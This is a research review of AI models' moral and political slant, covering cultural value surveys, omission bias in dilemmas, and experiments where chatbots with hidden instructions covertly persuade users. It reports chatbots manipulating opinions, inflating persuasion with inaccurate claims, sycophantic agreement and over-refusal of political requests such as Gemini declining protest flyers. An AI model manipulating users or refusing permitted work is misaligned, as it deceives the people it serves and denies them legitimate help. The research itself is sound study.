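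Osmonbekov (2026) notes in *AI models can't hallucinate away Chinese censorship* that the research does not show that China deliberately manipulated American models. China's government clearly intends to influence its readers, but any effect on ChatGPT could be a by-product. However, officials who read the study now have a reason to seek that effect.

Sometimes a company intends a rule but not its consequences. Osmonbekov also reports a test by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. On average, ten models refused 34% of requests for political criticism concerning countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% concerning freer ones, although the testers were in Australia. Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Cambodia's king, and when it refused such requests, its reasoning usually cited local laws. Google's Gemini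 3 Flash refused none of the requests for political material. The refusals could come from a general instruction to respect the law rather than a company-wide wish to protect foreign kings, which would not explain why the two models differ.

The cause of DeepSeek's slant is harder to identify. Its R1 model gave a more pro-China answer than GPT-4o to 99% of the questions that Waight and colleagues asked, in English as well as Chinese. The Chinese government regulates the company, which makes deliberate control plausible, but DeepSeek's models probably also learned from more Chinese text. Researchers cannot tell from the answers alone whether the slant comes from deliberate control, the training text or both.

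Evidence that a slant was intended has to come from outside the model's answers, such as from training guidelines, internal messages or a dated change to a system prompt. Even the Grok episode shows only that somebody made a change, which xAI said it had not authorized. Companies can still be responsible for a slant they never wanted. If about 1,000 training prompts can remove much of a slant, a company that knows about one and leaves it in place has chosen to keep it, though that is a different accusation from having introduced it.

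## Moral assumptions in answers, and whether moral advice moves people

An answer can be accurate, fluent and politically even-handed and still start from a moral assumption the user does not share. Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether to move her 84-year-old father into a care home. She explains that he has fallen twice, wants to stay in his flat, and needs more help than she can give while working full time.

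An answer based on personal autonomy might begin, "The decision is your father's, as long as he understands the risks." It would then cover alarms, paid carers and how to find out whether he can still decide for himself.

An answer based on family duty might begin, "Before you look at homes, ask what the family can do. Could he move in with you, or could your brother take the weekends?" The assumption is that a care home is a last resort and that the daughter should arrange her job around her father's needs.

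An answer based on overall welfare might instead begin, "Compare how each option would affect everyone. Another fall could be serious, and you may not be able to keep this up for years." It could recommend the home over his objections if the expected benefits were large enough.

None of these answers mentions a moral theory, and all of them could cite the same facts about falls and costs. They differ over who decides and what needs a justification. The autonomy answer requires a justification for overriding the father's wishes, and the duty answer requires one for handing his care to strangers. The welfare answer treats both as drawbacks to weigh against the benefits. A daughter who sees only one answer may not notice that it already assumes who decides and what needs a justification.

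### Moral dilemmas and the preference for inaction

Researchers often look for moral assumptions by giving models dilemmas written for people. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, asked models whom a self-driving car should spare. The models broadly shared people's preferences, such as saving more lives and putting humans before pets, but tended to be more uncompromising. But Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgements were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

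*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) included a test of this sensitivity. The study gave 13 moral dilemmas and nine cooperation problems to 285 Americans and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). In the dilemmas, which included assisted suicide and whistleblowing, the models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. The models were also more altruistic than people in the cooperation problems.

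Omission bias, a preference for inaction, can reverse a model's advice when the default changes. Suppose no place in the care home is booked and the daughter asks whether to book one. Answering "no" keeps her father in his flat. If his place is already booked for Monday and she asks whether to cancel it, answering "no" sends him to the home. A model that answers "no" both times has favoured inaction rather than either outcome.

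Cheung and colleagues also found a bias toward answering "no", which people did not show. A model with this bias might answer "no" to both "Should I move him?" and "Should I keep him here?" Both biases appeared again in everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum. They were strong in the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 but absent from the base model, which suggests that training a model as a chatbot can introduce them.

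Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, built a larger test with 218 dilemmas, each in two versions with opposite defaults. In one dilemma, a friend can put an injured deer out of its misery, and will do so either only if the driver agrees or unless the driver objects. The share of dilemmas in which a model chose inaction both times ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B. Larger models had lower rates than smaller ones from the same family, such as 17% for the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 and 27% for the 9-billion one. Gemini's low rate overstates its consistency, because it chose action both times in 23% of the dilemmas.

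These rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary use, because Lee and colleagues kept only dilemmas on which simulated followers of different moral philosophies disagreed. The average rate was about 30% on these dilemmas and 17% on a random sample from the full pool. The test also cannot separate omission bias from the bias toward "no", because inaction always meant answering "no". Having models state a moral principle before answering reduced the rate on average, while having them give a tentative answer and then argue against it raised it.

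### Comparing models with people in many countries

Dilemmas can show that a model is inconsistent, but not whose values its answers resemble. To study that, researchers usually use the World Values Survey, whose latest wave has more than 1,000 respondents in each country, according to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025).

Researchers often ask models ten questions, including how important God is and whether abortion can be justified, and use the answers to place each model on a map of countries' values. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival values, which stress physical and economic security, to self-expression values, which stress personal freedom and tolerance. In 2024, Tao and colleagues found that five GPT models clustered near English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

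Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the exercise with 12 models and 88 countries. Two models refused to answer too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four Chinese models, all fell in the self-expression half. Yi-6B, a Chinese model, was closest to the average position that Tao's team had reported. Models can therefore lean Western even when their developers are not Western, and shared training text may explain this better.

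The exact positions are much less reliable. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units, about as far as some countries are from each other. Nguyen and Ahmad compare this kind of noise with the differences between models:

$$\text{noise-to-signal ratio}=\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}+\sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

The numerator of the ratio is the standard deviation (SD) of a model's answers when the same question is repeated, plus their SD when the instructions are reworded. The denominator is the SD of the different models' average answers. If these three SDs were 0.3, 0.9 and 1.0, the ratio would be 1.2, and a single test could not reliably distinguish the model from the average model. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 combinations of model and question.

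This is a good reason to distrust a ranking of models, but it does not undermine the finding that they fall in the same half of the map. A bigger limitation is that each model was told to answer as a human being, so the results may reflect how a model portrays a typical person rather than the values behind its advice. The ten questions also do not cover duties to parents, so a model's position on the map does not show how it would answer the daughter.

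Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested whether models adapt to a user's country. They asked four models 101 questions from the survey and measured how far each answer was from local people's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how much closer the models came to local people's answers than when they were asked in English with no country named. Negative numbers mean the models' answers moved further away.

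| Model | Asked in the local language | Told the user's country | Asked to predict a local person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | +0.007 | +0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | +0.018 | +0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.012 | +0.038 | +0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | +0.034 |

GPT-5.4's answers were initially about 0.34 away from those of local people. Telling it the user's country closed 2% of that distance, while asking it to predict local people's answers closed 21%. The model evidently had information about local values that it did not use in its own answers. The distance shrank most on topics such as religion and gender roles, and less on trust in institutions and democracy.

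Part of the remaining distance comes from giving a single answer rather than from disagreement. A model that gives one answer cannot match a divided population, even if it can accurately predict how that population would respond. If a country splits evenly on a yes-or-no question, for example, either answer is 0.5 from the public's.

Some evidence goes against a general Western lean. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026), a review, cites a study that used a different questionnaire and found GPT-4's answers closer to Chinese values than to American or Arab ones. But the review describes resemblance to Western countries as the recurring finding, even when researchers ask in other languages.

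### Values in real conversations

Few people ask an assistant survey questions, such as how important God is on a scale from 1 to 10. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) instead sampled 700,000 real conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025. The Anthropic team kept the 308,210 in which the answers depended more on judgment than on fact. Claude models then labelled the values in each conversation, such as "clarity" or "patient wellbeing", without any person reading it.

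This produced 3,307 different values. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). Most of these describe good service and would fit any of the three answers about the father. The moral differences are in rarer values that depend on the topic. "Mutual respect" and "healthy boundaries" were unusually common in relationship advice, and advice based on healthy boundaries limits what a family may ask of a daughter. "Filial piety" was among the many rare values.

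How often a value appears in Claude's answers depends on what people ask as well as on Claude. If few users mention their parents, filial piety will be rare even if Claude always brings it up when they do, so its rarity doesn't show that Claude neglects family duty.

In conversations where the labelling model detected user values, Claude supported those values about two thirds of the time and resisted them about one time in twelve. Strong resistance mostly came when users sought harmful or unethical material. In a fifth of supportive exchanges, Claude expressed the same value as the user, which Huang and colleagues accept could be either suitable responsiveness or sycophancy.

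Using Claude to label Claude's values may make the results look better, since a model trained to be helpful may label responses as helpful too readily. Most of the conversations came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have long since replaced. The study is still the best evidence here of what users actually see, but it did not measure whether they changed their minds.

### Trolley problems and advice from ChatGPT

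Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) ran the best-known experiment on moral influence, reported in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*. In December 2022, they asked ChatGPT in several wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. Americans then read one of these answers before judging a trolley problem, in which a runaway tram is about to kill five people. In the "switch" version, someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the "bridge" version, the only way to stop it is to push a stranger off a bridge.

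The advice changed judgments in both versions, even when participants knew it came from ChatGPT. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), the same team repeated the bridge version with 1,269 people and removed the arguments from some of the advice. The table shows how many participants thought pushing the stranger was right. ChatGPT wrote all the advice, including what the researchers attributed to a "moral advisor".

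| Experiment and stated source | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, ChatGPT | 63% | 25% |
| 2022, moral advisor | 72% | 17% |
| 2023, ChatGPT, with reasons | 70% | 27% |
| 2023, ChatGPT, without reasons | 77% | 23% |
| 2023, moral advisor, with reasons | 75% | 18% |
| 2023, moral advisor, without reasons | 78% | 19% |

Giving reasons for the advice made no significant difference. Krügel and colleagues think that people welcome any advice that relieves them of a hard choice. The experiments also do not rule out that participants took the advice as a hint about what the researchers wanted. In the first experiment, 80% said they would have judged the same way without advice, but the judgments they said they would have made still differed depending on the advice they had read.

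Excluding participants may also have exaggerated the effect. The first experiment recruited 1,851 people, but the analysis included only the 767 who could later identify both the advice and its source. People who follow advice may remember it better, so they may be overrepresented in the analysis. The replication used the same kind of filter.

*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports a different result from Japan. Ikeda compared people who read advice written by GPT-4 with 111 people who received none. Without advice, 50.5% approved of diverting the tram and 22.5% of pushing the stranger. The advice significantly changed judgments in the switch version but not in the bridge version, where Krügel's team had found gaps of 38 to 59 percentage points. With roughly 110 people in each group, Ikeda would very probably have detected an effect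 that large.

Ikeda suggests that advice has less influence on judgments based on strong negative emotions, but this does not explain why Americans changed their answers about the same act. The two studies differed in country, advice and wording, and Ikeda's analysis excluded almost no participants. Moral advice can clearly change some judgments, but the very large effects in the bridge version may not hold elsewhere.

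ChatGPT's answers have also changed between versions. Krügel and colleagues report that a later version recognized the trolley problem and no longer took a side, while *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* describes a shift toward saving the greater number of people.

### Conversations about more ordinary choices

A conversation gives a chatbot more chances to influence someone than a single paragraph does. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people in Hong Kong rate how wrong certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, on a nine-point scale. A chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings then discussed some of the cases with them. When it argued for a stricter view, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for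 leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and was 7.0 two weeks later.

The chatbot always pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people answer again. Conversations on unrelated subjects produced no average change, but the initial ratings in that comparison were already near the middle, so upward and downward drift could have cancelled out. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out drift as the explanation, but the sample was small, and the study tested deliberate persuasion rather than an assistant's normal advice.

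*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) came closer to normal use. It asked 200 Americans to advise people facing real dilemmas, such as a 23-year-old who wants to move out but provides most of the care for a disabled sibling. Some participants first discussed a dilemma with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash, which had instructions not to recommend anything. The rest read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations already in the dilemma. Everyone then filled in a questionnaire about their own values.

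Participants who had talked with a model gave more weight to personal concerns relative to social ones than those who had read the summary, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. This shift came mainly from higher ratings for values such as achievement, with little drop in stated concern for others. The shift had disappeared by the next task, which involved no AI.

This is good evidence that a conversation can briefly change which values people have in mind, even without a recommendation. It is weaker evidence that the models promoted individualism, because the conversations took longer than reading the summary and could raise new considerations. The researchers also did not measure whether the participants' advice favoured the personal option. The participants were advising strangers, and a daughter deciding about her own father might resist the influence more, or might return to the assistant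 many times and be influenced more.

The evidence on the inaction bias has a similar gap. Maier told Dolan that it is still an open question how much the biases he and his colleagues found influence people in practice.

### Shared values or Western ones

Developers publish some of the values they train for. Under Anthropic's framework, Claude should be helpful, honest and harmless, and many of the values that Huang and colleagues found fit under those headings. One defence of these aims is that people everywhere value honesty and avoiding harm, but critics say the mix of values is Western, liberal or corporate.

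The cross-country comparisons do not test the developers' defence directly, because they mostly cover matters such as religion, authority and sexuality. The defence is plausible, but people who all value honesty can still disagree about what should outweigh it. Suppose the father has dementia and asks when he is going home. One family may think he deserves the truth, and another may think a comforting lie is kinder. Both families value honesty and want to avoid harm, so training an assistant to do the same does not settle what it should say.

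The critics' description of the models' answers as Western is better supported, because many studies have found that pattern across many models. But it describes average answers to survey questions, and the measurements are noisy, so it is risky to say that a particular model has the values of a particular country. The models are "liberal" in the sense that they fall in the self-expression half of the map, which reflects attitudes to personal freedom rather than support for a party.

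The prominence of professionalism and helpfulness in Claude's conversations gives the corporate charge some support. Part of that prominence may come from the users, whose most common values included efficiency and professionalism, and many of whom presumably wanted help with work. A professional tone also reveals little about an answer's moral assumptions, because an assistant could give the daughter any of the three answers in that tone.

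## Survey experiments: what one slanted answer or conversation does

A paragraph of moral advice can change how some people judge a dilemma. Researchers have run similar experiments on political opinions, ranging from mild ones, where people read a history summary the model wrote without being told to slant it, to strong ones, where they talk with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. The results vary widely, partly because the experiments differ in how strongly the AI pushes a view and partly because they use different comparison groups.

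### An ordinary history summary

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested the mildest treatment. They had 1,912 Americans read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, which involved 65,000 workers, and about student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Some participants read summaries from Wikipedia, and the rest read one of three versions by GPT-4o. The researchers told the model to write the default version as a historian and teacher, and used survey data to give it liberal or conservative opinions for the other two. All the versions were factually accurate.

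Participants then gave their views on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 SD more liberal |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 SD more liberal |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | 0.13 SD more conservative |

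The default summary moved readers half as far as the deliberately liberal one. Shu and colleagues describe this small change, a tenth of a point, as a shift from a moderate stance toward a somewhat liberal one. They can do so only because the two averages fall on either side of 3.5.

The result is also fragile, because the default summary had no significant effect on liberals, moderates or conservatives when the researchers analyzed each group separately. Small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a further analysis moderately supported the conclusion that there was no effect. The liberal version moved all three groups by about 0.2 points, while the conservative version had a significant effect only on conservatives.

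The researchers asked for opinions once, after each reading, so they could not tell whether the shift lasted. GPT-4o also framed many similar events in a liberal way, including anti-union protests, but no readers saw those summaries.

### What the comparison group decides

The 0.14 SD is the effect of reading GPT-4o's default account of the strike instead of Wikipedia's, which is useful to know because many people are making that switch. It doesn't isolate the effect of GPT-4o's slant, because Wikipedia is not a neutral point either. If Wikipedia's account leaned slightly to the right, a perfectly balanced default version from GPT-4o could produce the same result.

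Suppose researchers randomly divide people into five groups and then ask them to rate their support for a rent cap from 0 to 100. The numbers are invented.

| What the group saw | Average support | Effect of the slanted chatbot against this group |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot slanted in favour of the cap | 58 | – |
| Neutral chatbot | 55 | 3 |
| Wikipedia article | 53 | 5 |
| Nothing | 50 | 8 |
| Chatbot slanted against the cap | 48 | 10 |

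The same chatbot can correctly be said to have an effect of 3, 5, 8 or 10 points, depending on what it is compared with. Comparing it with a neutral chatbot isolates the effect of the slant, because both groups had a conversation and learned about rent caps. Comparing it with no conversation adds the effect of whatever people learned, including facts that a balanced answer would have contained. A campaign deciding whether to pay for a chatbot would want that larger number. Comparing two chatbots with opposing slants adds their effects together, so it is hard to tell from the result what either would do alone.

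Some studies instead compare people's answers before and after a conversation. Without a control group, it is hard to distinguish persuasion from the drift toward the middle that complicated the Hong Kong study of moral advice.

### A chatbot with a hidden slant

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats to talk with GPT-3.5. Hidden instructions gave the model a liberal slant for some participants and a conservative slant for others, while the rest talked with a neutral version as the control. None of the participants knew that the chatbot might be slanted.

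In the first task, participants learned about obscure topics such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end than a standard one. They mostly used the chatbot like a search engine. In about 81% of the opening questions, they asked what the topic was, and only about 6% of participants wanted the model's opinion.

The researchers estimated how each slant changed the odds of an opinion moving to the right. For Democrats who discussed a conservative-backed topic with the conservative chatbot, the coefficient was 0.98, which means their odds of a larger rightward shift were about 2.7 times ($e^{0.98}\approx 2.7$) those of Democrats who used the neutral chatbot. On liberal-backed topics, the conservative chatbot roughly quadrupled the odds for both parties.

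On those liberal-backed topics, the liberal chatbot had no detectable effect beyond that of the neutral chatbot. Fisher and colleagues think this is because the neutral chatbot had already shifted participants from both parties to the left, with little room to move further. If so, a comparison with people who had no conversation would have found a liberal shift from both chatbots. Using a neutral chatbot as the control can therefore hide some of the influence being measured.

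In the second task, participants played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. Democrats who consulted the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who consulted the liberal chatbot raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut the share for public safety by 6.6. All four changes differed significantly from those in the neutral group. The slanted chatbots used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one but emphasized different considerations, with the conservative chatbot, for example, talking more about security.

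This is good evidence that a one-sided chatbot can move people toward the other party's positions while they are gathering information. But the slant was much stronger than that of an ordinary assistant. On the Political Compass Test, the neutral version declined to take a stance on 76% of the questions, compared with 6% for the conservative version and none for the liberal one. The team measured only immediate effects, and the unfamiliar topics probably made opinions easier to move.

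### Slanted suggestions while writing

A writing assistant can influence people without answering a question. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users’ Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote unaided. The others saw text suggested by GPT-3 about a second and a half after each pause in their typing, and could accept it word by word. Hidden instructions to the model slanted its suggestions either for or against social media.

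At first, GPT-3's suggestions tended to match the writer's view when the writer argued strongly against the assigned side. The researchers kept the suggestions on the assigned side by inserting a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. A writing assistant may have less influence in ordinary use because its suggestions match what the writer has already said.

The suggestions affected both participants' posts and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. However, the control group had no assistant, so the comparison can't separate the effect of writing with suggestions from the effect of the arguments in them.

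*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, reports two experiments with 2,582 people. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools. One group got AI suggestions in favour of testing as they wrote, one wrote unaided, and one read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. Those who got suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote unaided, according to Dolan (2026) in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. The suggestions also had a larger effect than the list, so the arguments alone do not explain the shift.

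Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested words. This suggests that seeing the suggestions can be enough to influence people, although these participants chose not to accept them and so may differ from the control group in other ways.

The second experiment, with 1,097 people, covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had asked participants for their opinions weeks earlier. Those who got slanted suggestions moved toward the AI's side, while the control group did not. Most of the people who got slanted suggestions considered them reasonable and balanced, and did not think the assistant had influenced them.

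Neither experiment shows whether the shift lasts. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the mechanism is also unknown. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have just written, or the AI's arguments may be easier to remember when the survey begins.

### Chatbots told to persuade

In the best-known experiments, researchers explicitly told chatbots to change people's minds. In a study in *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) explains that the chatbot was told to be respectful, stick to facts and tailor its arguments to each person's stated preferences. Participants rated the candidates before and after the conversation, which lasted about six minutes.

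A pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, and a pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points toward Trump, according to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*. The first shift is about four times the effect of traditional video ads in the 2016 and 2020 elections. Roughly a third of the overall effect remained a month later; the same share of the 3.9-point shift would be 1.3 points.

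Similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118 people) moved opposition supporters by up to 10 points. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the largest shift was among about 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalizing psychedelics. Americans had presumably heard far more about Trump than about that measure, so a chatbot could tell them less that was new about him.

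David Rand, a senior author, said that roughly one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland switched their answer when asked how they would vote that day, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). The participants had just finished talking with the chatbot and knew it would try to persuade them, so this does not mean that a tenth of real votes would change.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examines what makes such chatbots persuasive. In three studies, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The average effect, relative to a control group that had no persuasive conversation, was 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. One month after talking with GPT-4o, participants still showed 36–42% of the initial effect, so about 4 points of a 10-point shift would remain.

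In Hackenburg's study, a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions by about 10 points, compared with about 7 for a 200-word message it wrote. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one. Hackenburg's evidence is more convincing because the sample was much larger.

The researchers also changed the models and their instructions to see what made them more persuasive.

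| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Adding information about the user | 0.4 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Selecting the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Replacing GPT-4o's August 2024 version with that of March 2025 | 3.5 |

Personalization, which people often worry about most, increased persuasion the least. The number of factual claims mattered much more. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, although this is a correlation across different instructions to the models.

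When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. An AI model rated the claims' accuracy, but its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. A model that makes as many points as it can may run out of true ones. The most persuasive combination of methods had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and almost 30% of the claims it produced were inaccurate.

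Lin's team also found that chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even when instructed to stick to facts.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports later experiments that compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The AI was more persuasive than even skilled people with strong incentives to win.

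### Why a stronger push does not always have a larger effect

Shifts on different scales are easier to compare as percentages of each scale's length. The lowest and highest answers on a five-point scale are four points apart, so a shift of 0.10 points is 2.5% of the scale's length.

| Experiment | What the AI did | Shift, as share of the scale | Left after a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shu and colleagues | Summarized history in its default style | 2.5% | Not measured |
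| Williams-Ceci and colleagues, first experiment | Suggested slanted text | about 12% | Not measured |
| Lin and colleagues, likely Trump voters | Argued for Harris | 3.9% | about a third of the overall effect |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Argued for a policy | 9.4% | 36–42%, for GPT-4o |

The unprompted summary had the smallest effect. Slanted autocomplete suggestions about school testing moved people about three times as far as a chatbot that openly argued for Harris. But people usually have firmer views on Trump than on standardized tests, and Lin's own results ranged from about 2 points to more than 10 depending on the contest, so this comparison doesn't show that autocomplete is more persuasive than debate.

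Shu's experiment provides the clearest evidence that a stronger slant has a larger effect, because the liberal framing doubled the shift while the readers, events and questions were the same. Between studies, the topic may matter as much as the strength of the slant.

Hackenburg's results also make it harder to separate informing from persuading. The most effective persuaders gave people a lot of facts and evidence, which users also want from a good answer. An assistant that gives a detailed answer and happens to select mostly one side's facts could be quite persuasive without being told to persuade. No experiment here tested this directly, because Hackenburg's models all had a position to defend.

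### Warnings and knowledge about AI

A warning might protect people from a slanted chatbot if they can discount what it tells them. Some warnings halve the chatbot's effect and others don't reduce it, so the evidence seems contradictory at first.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared two kinds of disclosure. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked with a GPT-5.6 chatbot that argued for a policy and was instructed to hide this aim. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no disclosure and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. It rose by only 6.3 points when the label came with the chatbot's aim and actual instructions.

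The label probably failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of participants in every group, including the one with no label, knew they had talked with an AI. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to tell users they are dealing with AI. This experiment suggests that such a notice alone will do little to reduce persuasion.

A warning can help protect users from persuasion even if it does not reveal what a particular chatbot has been instructed to do. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some of their 3,208 American participants a short lesson before they talked with a chatbot. The lesson explained that people can instruct language models to persuade or manipulate, and that models may present information selectively. The chatbot argued about housing policy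 in one study and about one of 15 political questions in the other. The control group talked with the same kind of chatbot without the lesson.

Overall, the warnings reduced the shift in opinion by 48%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Also telling participants which side the chatbot would take made no significant difference. Participants' general trust in AI did not fall significantly, so the warnings do not seem to have worked by making people distrust AI altogether.

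The figure of one half is less precise than it sounds, however. The average reduction was 2.1 points on a 100-point scale, and the average shift without a warning was 8.4 points, which suggests a reduction closer to a quarter. The two calculations probably differ because they weight the two studies and their topics differently, but the warning helped by either measure.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested warnings about political slant much like those a critic of ChatGPT might give its users. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six views that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing. ChatGPT, instructed not to invent evidence, then tried to persuade each person of the economists' view in three rounds of conversation.

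Without a warning, agreement with the rejected view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. A notice that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to prevent it made no detectable difference. A warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party reduced the fall to 0.93. A stronger version also described the political donations and statements of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and showed a photo of him beside Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi, whichever the participant was likely to dislike. It reduced the fall to 0.86, or 28% less persuasion than without a warning.

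People who saw the stronger warning stayed engaged, writing more and arguing back more. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also found more counterarguing when people knew the chatbot's aim, but they measured it after the change in opinion, so they cannot establish that it was the cause.

| Information given to users | Change in persuasion |
|---|---|
| "AI-generated" label | None detected |
| AI may be biased, no side named | None detected |
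| AI's training data favours the other party | 23% less |
| The same, with Altman's politics | 28% less |
| People can instruct AI to persuade | 46% less |
| This chatbot's aim and instructions | about 50% less |

Warnings seem to work when they give people reason to suspect that the chatbot favors one side. Telling people only that it is an AI, or that it can be wrong, seems to change little. This pattern is plausible but not established, because it comes from comparing three studies on different topics.

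In the writing experiments, Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some people that the suggestions were biased, either before or right after they wrote, and neither warning reduced the shift in their views. People may find it harder to argue against slanted text when it appears in the middle of their own sentence. Noticing a slant did not seem to protect people in Fisher's experiment either. About 54% of those with a slanted chatbot recognized the slant, and they moved about as much as those who did not. But this comparison is weak, because being strongly influenced may have changed how people judged the chatbot.

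Fisher and colleagues also found hints that people who considered themselves more knowledgeable about AI were less easily influenced. The difference was clear only for Democrats on conservative-backed topics, and it may reflect education or interest in politics rather than knowledge of AI. Orchinik and Rand's lesson is better evidence because it was randomly assigned, but it is only a paragraph long, so it cannot show what a deeper understanding of AI would do.

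Reducing persuasion can also keep people from accepting accurate corrections. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings left more people with views that the evidence counts against. In the group with no warning, 34.4% gave up the view entirely, compared with 22.1% in the group that saw the stronger warning. A politician who calls an assistant biased could therefore make voters less receptive to both its slanted answers and its accurate corrections. None of these studies tested whether people can learn to resist a misleading answer while still accepting a good one.

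### Paid attention and assigned topics

These experiments cannot show how often people would read such texts or have such conversations on their own. DiGiuseppe and Robison paid participants about $12–13 an hour, and Fisher's team paid $15. Participants had to read the assigned text or send a minimum number of messages. Outside a study, they could close the chat after one line or never open it.

Paid participants in Hackenburg's studies did more than the minimum, though. They could stop after two turns without losing money but continued for seven on average, or about nine minutes. That suggests some interest, at least among people who had already agreed to take a survey. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would sustain such demanding political conversations outside a survey.

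The researchers also chose the topics, often in ways that made a shift easier to find. Fisher's team picked issues that few people knew about. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr picked 60 issues that had produced relatively large shifts in Hackenburg's work. DiGiuseppe and Robison had ChatGPT argue only with people who disagreed with it. These choices make sense for testing a warning, since there must be a shift for the warning to reduce. But they make the size of the measured shifts a poor guide to what happens when users pick their own questions, which may be about issues they already have firm views on.

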